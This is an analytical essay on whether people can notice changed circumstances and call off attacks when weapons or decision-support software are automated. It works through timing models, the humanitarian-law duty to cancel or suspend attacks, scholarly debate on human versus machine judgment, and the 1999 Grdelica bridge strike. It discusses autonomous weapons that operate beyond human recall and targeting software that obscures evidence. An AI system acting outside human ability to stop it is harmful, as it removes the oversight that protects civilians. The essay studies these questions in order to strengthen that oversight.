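# Noticing a change and stopping an attack: human intervention in AI-enabled targeting

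## What it takes to notice a change and stop an attack

Armed forces choose most targets some time before a weapon hits them, and the facts behind the choice can change in the meantime. Civilians may arrive, a fighter may surrender, or a barracks may become a school. Human intervention in targeting means a person notices such a change and calls off the attack before the weapon strikes. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. They can do so only if they learn of the change in time and still have a way to stop the weapon. Software is now used in targeting, either to recommend targets to people or to select and attack them directly.

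An invented attack shows what has to go right. A commander approves a missile strike on a warehouse where an enemy unit keeps rockets. A drone has watched the site for an hour, and its camera has shown only soldiers. The crew launches the missile. While it is in the air, a minibus stops at the gate and a family climbs out. Their arrival is a change in circumstances: a new fact that would make the attack unlawful or unwanted if the attacker knew it. The operator, meaning the person who runs or watches the weapon and can act on it, has the drone's picture on a screen and a control that steers the missile away. Six steps must now succeed, in this order:

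1. A sensor registers the change. The drone's camera has to be pointing at the gate, with a picture sharp enough to show people.
2. The information reaches the operator. Here it travels over a data link, the radio or satellite connection that carries images to the operator and commands back.
3. The operator understands it. The shapes on the screen are civilians, and they will still be there when the missile lands.
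4. Someone with authority decides. The operator may have to ask the commander.
5. The command reaches the weapon.
6. The weapon can still obey. It needs enough height and speed to turn, and somewhere empty to come down.

All six steps have to work to stop an attack, so a good camera does not make up for a dead radio. If each step worked 19 times out of 20, independently of the others, all six would work in only about 74 attacks out of 100.

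Other writers give shorter lists. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) calls for a person supervising an autonomous system to be aware of the situation and have enough time and a way to intervene. McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022) lists only enough information and enough ability to affect the weapon. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* adds active mental participation in the attack and time to deliberate. All of these requirements fit the six steps. The finer division is useful because an armed force can install a working abort button without giving anyone permission to press it.

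### The time condition

The steps run one after another, and each takes time. The operator can stop the attack only if

T > d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆

where T is the time left before impact when the change occurs, and each d is the delay at one step. Suppose that the missile is 10 kilometres out and flies at 250 metres per second, so that it has 40 seconds left. The delays below are illustrative and describe no real weapon.

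| Step | Delay (seconds) | Running total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor registers the change | 5 | 5 |
| The information reaches the operator | 2 | 7 |
| The operator understands it | 5 | 12 |
| Someone with authority decides | 20 | 32 |
| The command reaches the weapon | 1 | 33 |
| The weapon turns away | 3 | 36 |

Stopping takes 36 seconds, so the crew can stop the attack only if the change comes in the first 4 seconds, while the missile is still more than 9 kilometres away. The end of those 4 seconds is the last moment to stop, which is the latest time a change can occur and still leave enough time to notice it, decide and act before the weapon strikes. If the minibus pulls up in the tenth second, the missile will hit the warehouse even if the operator sees the family clearly and the commander agrees at once that the attack must end.

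Asking for a decision takes 20 of the 36 seconds. If the operator may decide alone, stopping takes 16 seconds and the margin grows from 4 seconds to 24. A data link with no delay in either direction would add only 3 seconds to the margin. There is still a case for keeping the commander in the chain, because the commander may know why the warehouse matters or what stands where a diverted missile would fall. But waiting for the commander reduces the margin, and a force can work out by how much before the attack.

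The margin is also easily lost. If the operator needs ten seconds instead of five to make sense of the picture, the total rises to 41 seconds, and any change after the ten-kilometre mark leaves too little time to stop the attack. According to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (SIPRI, 2020), produced by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute with the ICRC, the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's execution of it can range from milliseconds to minutes. If that delay is one minute instead of the one second in the table, stopping takes 95 seconds, more than twice the remaining flight time.

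A slower weapon is only a limited help. Over the same 10 kilometres, a drone at 50 metres per second flies for 200 seconds, which leaves a margin of 164 seconds. With the same delays, a change in the last 36 seconds still comes too late to act on, because the length of that period depends on the delays and not on the speed. The longer flight also gives circumstances more time to change. Some slow weapons, however, can wait. A loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles an area until someone gives it a target or it finds one, can go round again while the crew looks more closely, provided that its link works and its fuel lasts.

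### Changes before launch and after it

The family in the example arrived after launch, when the crew had seconds and depended on a radio link. Many changes come earlier, between the choice of the target and the launch. There may then be days or months to act, and a message to the launch crew is enough to stop the attack. The danger is that nobody notices the change. Once a building is on a target list, people may stop looking at it or pointing sensors at it, and an army can then go a year without discovering that a barracks has become a school.

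McFarland notes that crews cannot actively guide every missile in flight, so for some weapons the last chance to stop an attack is at launch. With the delays in the table, a change must then come at least 32 seconds before the crew fires, plus the time it takes to tell them to hold. Before launch, checking the target again helps most. To stop an attack after launch, the crew needs a continuously updated picture of the target, a link to the weapon, and a weapon that can change course.

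### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Two kinds of system change this sequence, at different points. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the measurements match a stored description called a "target profile". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, counts mines, the guns that ships use against incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. The user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

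In the warehouse attack, the commander chose a target before the crew launched. With an autonomous weapon, this order is reversed. People activate the weapon before it selects a particular target, so they may have no particular building to re-check beforehand. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) points out that people can decide to use force further in advance than with traditional weapons, based on assumptions about later circumstances. According to SIPRI, the interval could be hours, days or even months.

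Of the six steps, an autonomous weapon removes the separate human decision about each strike. It can also remove both steps that use the data link, since it can operate where communications fail or an enemy jams them. An operator then can't see what is happening or send an order to stop. The sensor step also captures less information. For example, a munition that homes on radar signals may detect every radar in its area but not a family standing beside one.

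Designers can build in a partial substitute, a mechanism that makes the weapon shut down or destroy itself when it leaves a set area or its time runs out. It needs no link and no alert operator, but it responds only to conditions that someone foresaw. Current practice is also more cautious than the definition might suggest. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that forces use most of these weapons where there are no civilians. It adds that recent trends are loosening those limits.

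An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tools that combine satellite images, sensor data, social media and mobile phone signals to produce analyses, recommendations and predictions. The weapon used in the attack may be an ordinary one. All six steps formally remain, and the missile's flight takes as long as before.

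This software shortens the work before launch, but a force may use the time saved for more attacks instead of longer checks. A team that needs ten minutes to re-check a target can re-check six in an hour. If its headquarters, with the software's help, now approves thirty in an hour, the team cannot re-check 24 of them. The software can also hide part of the evidence. A person who sees coordinates and a score may not see that the image behind them is two years old, and so has no reason to suspect a change. According to *AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, people under time pressure find it hard to verify the recommendations independently, and the systems shape the range of choices before a person starts to choose.

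The same technology could also help forces stop an attack. The ICRC suggests tools that track civilian populations and alert forces to their presence, or that recognise the emblems of protected buildings. In the warehouse attack, such an alert might shorten the 12 seconds the operator took to grasp that the minibus had arrived. Whether decision support makes attacks easier or harder to stop therefore depends a good deal on whether its designers set it to search for reasons to hold fire as well as for targets.

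Some weapons fall between the two kinds. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats "last mile targeting" as a separate case, in which AI may take over the final approach after a weapon loses its connection to the operator. If a person picked the target and the software only keeps the weapon locked on to it, the weapon is not autonomous by the ICRC's definition. This makes little difference to the family at the gate, because nobody can call the weapon back once the connection is lost.

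### The person in the sequence

Militaries and diplomats say a human is "in the loop" when the system attacks only after a person approves, and "on the loop" when it attacks unless a person stops it. If something fails before the operator acts, such as the radio link, an in-the-loop system does not attack, but an on-the-loop system does.

However, requiring a person to approve every attack does not protect against changes after the approval. The warehouse strike had a human in the loop, and the commander approved it properly. But after launch, the missile would hit unless someone intervened, as in an attack supervised by a human on the loop.

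Approvals also differ in how much thought they involve. SIPRI distinguishes four arrangements: a person deliberates over each target before any use of force; software offers a list of targets and a person chooses from it; software selects one target and a person approves it; or the weapon selects and attacks while a person keeps a veto. SIPRI accepts the second and third as human control if the person really deliberates, but warns that if the person merely rubber-stamps the software's suggestions, these could be autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rejects the third and fourth, arguing that a person thinking quickly and automatically settles on the suggested answer and does not look for missing evidence.

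*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The operator in the example first perceives a vehicle and some figures, then understands that the figures are civilians, and then projects that they will still be at the gate in half a minute. An operator who stops at the first level has no reason to act, even though the screen shows the scene correctly.

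Two common weaknesses undermine that grasp. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. An operator whose display still marks the warehouse as a valid target may take the figures at the gate for soldiers. Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they keep watch. An operator may spend most of their shifts on lawful attacks in which nothing changes, so the minibus is a rare event. Experiments have found both weaknesses in people who supervise automated targeting.

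Puscas describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as automation becomes more reliable, its supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and to be able to take over. Someone who has had nothing to do for hours must rebuild an understanding of the scene before acting, which lengthens the delay at the third step of the time condition. Designers can prompt operators to check the system's status or give them particular objects to search for, but one specialist whom Puscas interviewed held that only meaningful work keeps people attentive. The ICRC raises another possibility, a safeguard that always alerts the operator and leaves enough time to intervene before the system attacks. The alert would have to come early enough to allow for every remaining delay.

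Supervising an attack also takes enough people, because one person cannot easily watch the target, its surroundings and the weapon at once. SIPRI cites a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. By that count, a drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. SIPRI sees a high risk of over-trust when a lone operator controls several weapons, which is far fewer people than the formula requires.

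## The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Whether an armed force must provide those people, and the sensors and radio links they depend on, is partly a legal question. The closest treaty rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states. It provides that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule does not mention abort buttons, data links or how an attacker is supposed to find out that the facts have changed.

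### Who has to act

The rules in Article 57(2)(a) on checking targets and choosing weapons bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the rule on cancelling does not specify whom it binds. The natural reading is that it applies to anyone who learns of the change and can act on it, including the operator steering the missile.

Even the narrower phrase in Article 57(2)(a) applies well down the ranks. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) recounts that Switzerland objected at the drafting conference that the phrase could make junior soldiers bear their superiors' responsibility, and announced that it would apply the phrase only to high commands. But the official commentary of 1987 records that a very large majority of delegations wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where junior officers may have to make grave decisions about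 civilians.

The person closest to the strike is often badly placed to notice a reason to stop it. Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot flies to bomb an enemy position in poor weather. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has reviewed the target. The pilot cannot see it properly and relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot can call off the attack but will probably not learn of a reason to do so unless somebody else passes it on. The duty therefore depends on a chain of people. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, holds intelligence services responsible for unreliable information and commanders responsible for bad decisions based on good information.

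### What triggers the duty

An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barracks that has become a school meets neither condition. Some targets change status much faster, such as the ICRC's example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. The status of tanks, warships and military radars is more stable because their military character doesn't depend on who is using them.

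Specially protected objects include hospitals, cultural monuments, and dams and nuclear power stations whose destruction could release dangerous forces. Some of these can lose their protection in narrow circumstances, so an operator who recognises a dam may still need to know what the enemy is using it for.

Excessive civilian harm is the hardest trigger to apply, because the arrival of civilians does not by itself oblige anyone to stop the attack. In the warehouse attack, the building still holds rockets when the family climbs out of the minibus. Someone has to weigh the expected deaths against the advantage of destroying the rockets. If the enemy is about to fire them at a city, the attack may remain lawful. If soldiers removed most of the rockets during the night, there is much less advantage to weigh against the same expected deaths. Someone watching the drone's video can see the family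 but cannot tell from the video how valuable the target is.

Before launch, the crew can avoid that weighing by suspending the attack until the minibus leaves. Article 57 separately requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, even where the harm would not be excessive, so a crew that loses nothing by waiting ten minutes should generally wait.

The Protocol sets no standard of proof for "becomes apparent", though a vague worry is presumably not enough. Elsewhere, it requires an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that a school or house is not serving the enemy's military action and that a person is a civilian. Quéguiner concludes that an attacker in doubt must obtain more information before launching.

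### People who surrender or are wounded

Surrendering and wounded fighters are not civilians, so the weighing of civilian harm under Article 57(2)(b) does not include them. Article 41 of the Protocol protects them directly by prohibiting attacks on anyone who is surrendering or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless. An attacker who recognises such a person must hold fire, even if that person was a valuable target a minute earlier.

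Surrender is difficult even for people to recognise, and there is no single agreed way to signal it. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC warns that a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look much the same to a sensor as one who is about to shoulder a weapon. It also notes that a person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC argues that a force that released large numbers of autonomous weapons unable to recognise surrender or unconsciousness might break the separate ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. Partly for these reasons, it wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

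### What is feasible

The law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian considerations. A commander may consider the danger to a reconnaissance crew, enemy jamming, or the chance that a mobile rocket launcher will drive off while analysts study another image.

Feasibility also depends on the equipment a force has. According to Quéguiner, the Protocol obliges states to make systematic use of the most effective means reasonably available, but not to buy sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. An army without drones may attack based on a scout's report, but an army with an idle drone overhead has less excuse for doing so. Quéguiner adds that if time has passed between the decision and the attack, the attacker must update the information to check that the target has not changed, a requirement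 that applies directly to old target lists.

Targets that appear suddenly leave less time for checks, so armies use faster procedures for them. Quéguiner cites Human Rights Watch's finding that, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American estimates of civilian harm generally worked well for planned targets but not for these fleeting ones. On this view, urgency can shorten a check, but the procedure must still allow time for precautions.

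The duty is harder to apply when an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets too fast for anyone to intervene. The ICRC rejects the defence that intervention was therefore not feasible and not legally required. In its view, feasibility includes what the attacker could have done with a different weapon, so if a slower weapon under human supervision was available and would have reduced the harm, the law may have required the attacker to use it. Without this reading, the duty would have much less practical effect, because a force could avoid it by buying weapons that act too fast for human intervention.

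### States outside the Protocol

Several military powers, including the United States, Israel, Iran and India, have never ratified Additional Protocol I, but they are still bound by customary law, which is general practice that states accept as law. The ICRC's study of customary law lists the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as Rule 19. The treaty states this duty without qualification, while the customary rule requires a party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend.

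Lawyers who defend autonomous weapons accept that states have a legal duty to cancel or suspend attacks, but its requirements are disputed. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, accept that most of its rules on conducting attacks reflect customary law. Jensen describes the precautions in Article 57(2) as binding on every state that uses weapons.

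### Must an attacker keep the means to learn and to stop?

On a narrow reading, Article 57(2)(b) applies only to what the attacker happens to learn. The crew must turn the missile away if they learn of the family while it can still turn, but if no news reaches them, nothing has become apparent and nobody has breached the duty. On a wide reading, the attacker must also maintain, as far as feasible, the means to get such news and act on it.

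The wording favours the narrow reading, because a duty to stop if something becomes apparent does not normally oblige anyone to look for it. Military practice also supports this reading. Jensen observes that nobody can cancel some attacks, such as launching a missile or firing a field cannon, once they have begun. Up to the launch, the attacker must keep applying the law and stop if circumstances change. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, note that catapults and thrown rocks had the same limitation. If Article 57(2)(b) required an ability to recall every weapon, it would have outlawed artillery, and no state believes that it did. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 paper that tests language models on military decisions, therefore goes too far in citing Article 57(2)(b) as a flat requirement that humans be able to intervene.

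The rest of Article 57 supports the wide reading. Its first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, reads "constant" as requiring awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. Jensen quotes this with approval. The ICRC holds that attackers must collect and analyse up-to-date information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack itself. An attacker who switched off a working camera to avoid learning anything would hardly be taking constant care, whatever "becomes apparent" means on its own.

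McFarland reaches a similar result by starting from the duties that the law of war places on people. People who bear a duty must keep the practical ability to carry it out, and McFarland therefore requires that they have enough information and enough ability to affect the weapon. The law does not specify an amount of human intervention, because it contains no rule about autonomous weapons and hardly any about how a person must control a weapon. If a person has no remaining duty that calls for intervention, the argument does not require that person to be able to intervene.

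It is harder to say how much capacity to intervene is enough. McFarland finds that some treaty provisions seem to set a very high standard, while practice tolerates much less. Armed forces use missiles that nobody can guide in flight, and they leave land and sea mines in place for long periods without direct supervision. The proposed solution is to treat intervention as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for and responds to developments that would raise the risk of a violation to an unacceptable level. Some of those risks are specific to autonomous weapons, such as a situation the software's developers never planned for, or a "runaway failure" that nobody can halt. On this approach, a weapon could need little supervision when released over empty ocean but a good deal over a main road.

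The comparison with shells and mines is weaker than it looks, though. A weapon that stays active for two hours gives civilians 240 times as long to arrive unnoticed as a shell that flies for 30 seconds. States did accept weapons that nobody could recall, but where those weapons stayed dangerous for long periods, as mines do, states kept adding rules to compensate. According to the ICRC, a 1907 treaty required certain sea mines to become harmless once the side that laid them lost control of them. Rules adopted in 1996 added fencing, monitoring and limits on how long landmines could stay active, and in 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines.

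### The case for advance limits and machines

Jensen argues that Article 57 does not require human judgment in targeting decisions. It requires a person or machine to determine whether the target is a military objective and whether the expected harm would be excessive. On this view, correct answers protect civilians, so if machines come to answer as well as people or better, requiring a person would lead to deaths for no legal reason. Jensen proposes a standard of the "best application possible" of the law instead of the best application humanly possible. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, made the related point in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law, but increasing it for its own sake is not a purpose of the existing treaties.

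People would still exercise control, but earlier, by choosing the area, the period and the kind of target, and by testing the weapon before use. If they chose well, unlawful strikes would be unlikely, and a supervisor would have little left to prevent. Jensen cites a suggestion that the Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering munition that attacks enemy radars, could serve as a model. It can stay airborne for up to nine hours, and its range limits provide some control without a person monitoring it. In Jensen's view, people would also remain responsible, because "those who plan or decide" includes the commanders who send the weapon into battle, and responsibility extends to those who develop, review and approve it.

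A machine might also stop faster. With the delays assumed in the warehouse example, a crew needs 36 seconds to halt the missile. If software on board could use the missile's camera to recognise the family and decide to stop within one second, stopping would take 9 seconds, including 5 for the sensor to register the change and 3 for the missile to turn away. The margin would grow from 4 seconds to 31, and jamming the radio would not prevent the software from stopping the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that combat may become too fast for human operators, and warn that an early ban could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than those now in use.

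Jensen's argument is strong, partly because Jensen concedes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack when circumstances change, based on evidence from outside or evidence the weapon itself gathers, and that a state must test for this before fielding them. Jensen and the ICRC disagree mainly over whether a person has to be the one who cancels.

### The replies

The ICRC argues that machines can carry out technical tasks but that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. Whether a building is a military objective depends on context, as does the value of destroying it, and no target profile could list all the relevant facts beforehand. In the ICRC's view, advance instructions are not a sufficient precaution on their own, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after the attacker has given them. A self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil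 the duty either. Designers should enable users to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time, and a weapon that does not allow this should at least be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

Jensen unexpectedly supports part of this position by quoting the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. Venkatasubramanian points out that a system learning to apply these rules would need precise labels for what is proportionate, and that the law may be vague by design. Jensen treats this as a technical limit that future systems might overcome.

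The ICRC's view remains contested as a statement of what the law already requires. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a SIPRI study that drew on a workshop with 27 legal experts, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) found that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to inform and carry out parts of their legal judgments, and that there is some limit to such reliance. States do not agree on where the limit lies or how far ahead a person may make the judgments.

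Before attacking, a force must do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object. Sari argues that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot complete this verification at activation, because no particular target exists yet. This undermines the claim that advance limits can discharge every precaution. It also creates a difficulty for the ICRC, which expects users to assess all possible strikes at activation and denies that machines may make legal judgments. If part of the duty remains after activation and nobody is watching, either the machine performs that part or it is left undone.

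Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law better than soldiers do, but still object to autonomous weapons. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not oblige anyone to carry them out. A soldier who may lawfully fire can decide not to, out of pity or because the killing seems pointless, whereas an autonomous weapon always applies force to the full extent that the law allows. They see the freedom to refrain as part of human dignity and of what keeps war humane, and would therefore prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control.

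A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that designers can program more restraint than the law demands. That would spare some people, but only in kinds of situation that someone had anticipated, whereas a soldier responds to the person in view. The argument from mercy does little to settle the meaning of Article 57(2)(b), because that provision concerns attacks that have become unlawful, and a soldier's mercy matters most when the attack is still lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky find only some support for their requirement in the general principles of the law of war, and more in human rights law.

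### A refugee column after 40 minutes

Suppose a commander releases an autonomous weapon over a stretch of road that an enemy unit is using. It can strike several times, and it attacks vehicles that match the profile of a troop carrier. The nearest civilians live in a town 10 kilometres away. The planners assume that the civilians would flee on foot at 5 kilometres an hour and take two hours to reach the road, so they limit the weapon's operation to two hours. As the weapon takes off, the townspeople leave on tractors at 15 kilometres an hour. They enter the area after 40 minutes, when the weapon has 80 minutes left.

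If nobody is watching the road to see the tractors, then on the narrow reading the commander has not breached the duty to cancel when the weapon hits a troop carrier in the middle of the column. The commander may still have broken other rules at the start. The ICRC requires users to allow for every reasonably foreseeable change across the whole area and period, and planners should foresee that farmers will flee on tractors. A half-hour limit would have kept the weapon and the refugees apart. But if the planners had good reason to believe the town was already empty, the narrow reading may leave nobody at fault.

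Suppose a neighbouring unit reports the column of refugees by radio at minute 45. The danger is now apparent. If the weapon can receive an order, the commander must weigh the expected harm and call the weapon off if that harm would be excessive. If it has no receiver, the commander can do nothing. The narrow reading excuses the commander just as it excuses a gunner whose shell is in the air, although the commander is unable to intervene for an hour and a quarter, compared with half a minute for the gunner.

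On the wide reading, the commander's choices before release matter more. If a surveillance drone was free, the commander should have had it over the road. If the force had a similar weapon with a working data link, the commander should have chosen that one, unless jamming would have made the link useless. If neither was available and the attack was urgent, the commander may be excused for going without them because they were not feasible, and the remaining precaution is a smaller area or a shorter period. The wide reading seems the better reading of Article 57 as a whole, because it leaves artillery lawful but does not let an attacker avoid the duty to stop by arranging to receive no information for two hours.

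In the final case, the weapon has a camera and software that breaks off an attack when it detects refugees. On Jensen's account, this could satisfy the duty with no person involved, and it would act well before the radio call at minute 45. A weapon that registers only the shape and heat of vehicles and accepts no orders would fail Jensen's test, because it could not cancel on either kind of evidence. If the weapon with the camera detected a real troop carrier among the tractors, it would have to assess whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. That would require an estimate of the military advantage of destroying the carrier now, after 40 minutes of fighting that the weapon has not tracked. Its designers could avoid the calculation with a rule stricter than the law, such as no strike within 200 metres of anyone who might be a civilian. The refugees' safety would then depend on whether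 the software could tell a trailer full of families under a tarpaulin from a truck full of soldiers.

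## The Grdelica bridge, 1999, and weapons that can be called off in flight

On 12 April 1999 an American aircraft fired a camera-guided weapon at a railway bridge in Serbia, and a passenger train reached the bridge while the weapon was in the air. The crew had a live picture of the bridge and a data link for steering the weapon, so they were far better able to stop the attack than a gunner who has fired a shell. The weapon hit the train, and a few minutes later the crew fired a second one, which also hit the train.

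### The two strikes

NATO had been bombing Yugoslavia for almost three weeks to make its government end its campaign in Kosovo. The bridge crosses the Južna Morava river in the Grdelica gorge, on a railway line that NATO said supplied Serb forces. The fullest official account is the June 2000 report of a committee that reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The committee put the strike at about 11.40 in the morning. The five-carriage train was travelling from Belgrade to Ristovac, on the Macedonian border.

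The committee called the weapons laser-guided bombs, but it also quoted John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, who said they were electro-optically guided, meaning they steer by a camera image. Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) reports that officials in Washington told the *New York Times* that an F-15E had fired an AGM-130, a rocket-boosted bomb with a television or infrared camera in its nose. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-130 Missile* fact sheet, a data link sends the camera's picture to a monitor in the cockpit. The weapon systems officer, the second member of the crew, can lock the weapon on to a point in the picture and let it guide itself, correct that lock during the approach, or steer by hand all the way.

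General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, described the attack to reporters the next day. The pilot launched the weapon from many miles away, could not see the bridge directly and watched it on a screen of about five inches. The pilot stared at the aim point and "worked it, and worked it", until the train appeared as a flash of movement "with less than a second to go". By then, Clark said, the weapon had locked on and the pilot could not dump it.

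The explosion cut the second carriage in half but left the bridge standing. The crew circled back and aimed at the end of the bridge opposite the side the train had come from. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the second weapon came in, and by Clark's account the train had slid forward into its path. *Keine Fragen mehr* (2000), in the German weekly Jungle World, reports that the two hits were a few minutes apart.

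Nobody has established how many people died. The committee gives at least ten, and Human Rights Watch (2000) counted 20. The Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Twenty Years of Rocketing the Train in Grdelica* gives 15 identified victims and an assumed total of more than 50.

### The speed of the video

Clark also played the video of both attacks, in which the train seems to dash into view. In January 2000 the German newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported that the tape ran too fast. The World Socialist Web Site (2000) published the newspaper's calculation in English. On the tape, 2.3 seconds pass between the train clearly entering the picture and the impact, which would mean that the train was travelling at 300 kilometres an hour. If its real speed was 100 kilometres an hour, the tape ran three times too fast and the real interval was 6.9 seconds.

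The newspaper thought 100 kilometres an hour was probably too high, and at 60 the interval would be 11.5 seconds. But CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* also reported a factor of nearly three. The ICTY committee considered a technical report by a German, Ekkehard Wenz, who argued that the crew had much longer than NATO claimed. The committee found that even on his estimate the crew had "less than 7 or 8 seconds in all probability". About seven seconds is the best figure available.

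NATO gave two explanations for the speeded-up footage. Its military spokesman blamed a software error in the computers that intelligence analysts used, while its chief spokesman, Jamie Shea, told Amnesty International that analysts had the tapes speeded up to get through each day's volume. Either explanation could be innocent, though the later handling of the error is harder to excuse. CBS News reported that NATO confirmed the error after an allegation in October 1999, but that the US Air Force saw "no reason" to announce it and the fast version stayed on NATO's website.

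A Pentagon spokesman, P.J. Crowley, said the correction changed nothing because the crew could not have diverted the weapon before the train came into view. That is true, but the dispute is about the seconds after it came into view. Clark's "less than a second" was the time left when the pilot noticed the train, while the newspaper's seven seconds was the time left when the train became visible. If both are right, the train was on the screen for about six seconds before anyone in the cockpit recognised it.

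### Where each attack could have stopped

The reported times fit into the six steps as follows.

| Step | First weapon | Second weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor registers the change | Train enters the picture about 7 seconds before impact | Crew know before launch that they have hit a train; smoke later hides the bridge |
| The information reaches the operator | Live picture by data link, delay unknown | Already in the cockpit |
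| The operator understands it | Less than 1 second before impact | Before launch, except for the train's exact position |
| Someone with authority decides | No time left | Crew decide to continue, with minutes available |
| The command reaches the weapon | No time left | Nobody sends a command to stop |
| The weapon turns away | No time left | Not attempted |

With the first weapon, understanding what the picture showed took up nearly all the time. The camera picked up the train and the link delivered the picture, but the person watching was concentrating on one point of a small screen, which Clark offered as the excuse. The committee added that whoever controlled the weapon was probably doing several things at once, including keeping the aircraft in the air, and considered it irrelevant whether that person was the pilot or the weapon systems officer. The distinction seems relevant, because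 the F-15E carries a second person so that someone other than the pilot can handle the weapons, and a weapon systems officer would have had more attention to spare for the picture.

Wenz went further and claimed that the officer had aimed at the train. The committee rejected this after studying the frames. The cross hairs stay on the bridge throughout, and the train appears only when the weapon is already in flight. The committee also noticed that the aim point drops a couple of feet in the last few seconds before impact. If the officer made that correction, the weapon was still accepting commands then, which is another reason to think the failure was one of recognition.

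Faster recognition might still not have saved the passengers, because a weapon needs time to move sideways. The distance it can shift is

s = ½at²

where a is its sideways acceleration and t is the time left. The AGM-130's agility is not public. If it could manage 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of a falling stone, it would shift 5 metres in the last second and 100 metres in the last 4.5. To land it 100 metres away, the officer would have had about 2.5 of the seven seconds to see the train, understand, decide and send the command. An officer who was expecting a train might have managed that, but one who was not expecting anything probably would not. There also had to be somewhere for the weapon to fall. The gorge had open slopes, but Clark's account does not mention any place that the crew had chosen beforehand.

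The first attack was easier to prevent before launch. Wenz estimated the bridge at 50 metres. If the train was about 150 metres long and travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, it needed about seven seconds to clear the bridge, so a launch ten seconds later would probably have hit an empty bridge. Amnesty International argues that the attacking aircraft or another one should have flown over first to check for trains. NATO could answer that this would have exposed the crew, since the AGM-130 is meant to let them attack from a distance, clear of air defences. But checking a railway timetable would have put nobody at risk, and the train was a numbered international service. A wartime timetable may be wrong by an hour, but the crew would at least have known to expect passenger trains.

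Before releasing the second weapon, the crew knew that they had hit a train and, unlike with the first, had minutes in which to hold fire. They released it because, in Clark's words, the pilot "believed he still had to accomplish his mission". The failure was therefore at the fourth step, the decision. Clark did not mention anyone asking a commander whether the order still stood.

Aiming at the other end of the 50-metre bridge gave the passengers little protection, because the weapon weighed 1.3 tonnes at launch. Clark said the train slid forward after the first hit. Early reports in The Independent's *Nato attack on train kills ten* suggested instead that the first hit had brought down the power cables and stranded the locomotive over the gorge. Either way, the crew had no good reason to think the train had left the bridge.

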